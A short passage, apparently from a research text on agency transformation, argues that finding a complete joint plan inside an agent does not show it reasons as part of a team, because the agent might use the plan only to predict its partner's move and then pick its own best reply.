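Finding a complete joint plan inside an agent would not prove agency transformation either. A benefactor might work out the best plan for the pair to predict what its partner will do, and then choose its best reply to that prediction. The researcher would still have to show that the plan leads to the agent's action directly, rather than through the prediction.
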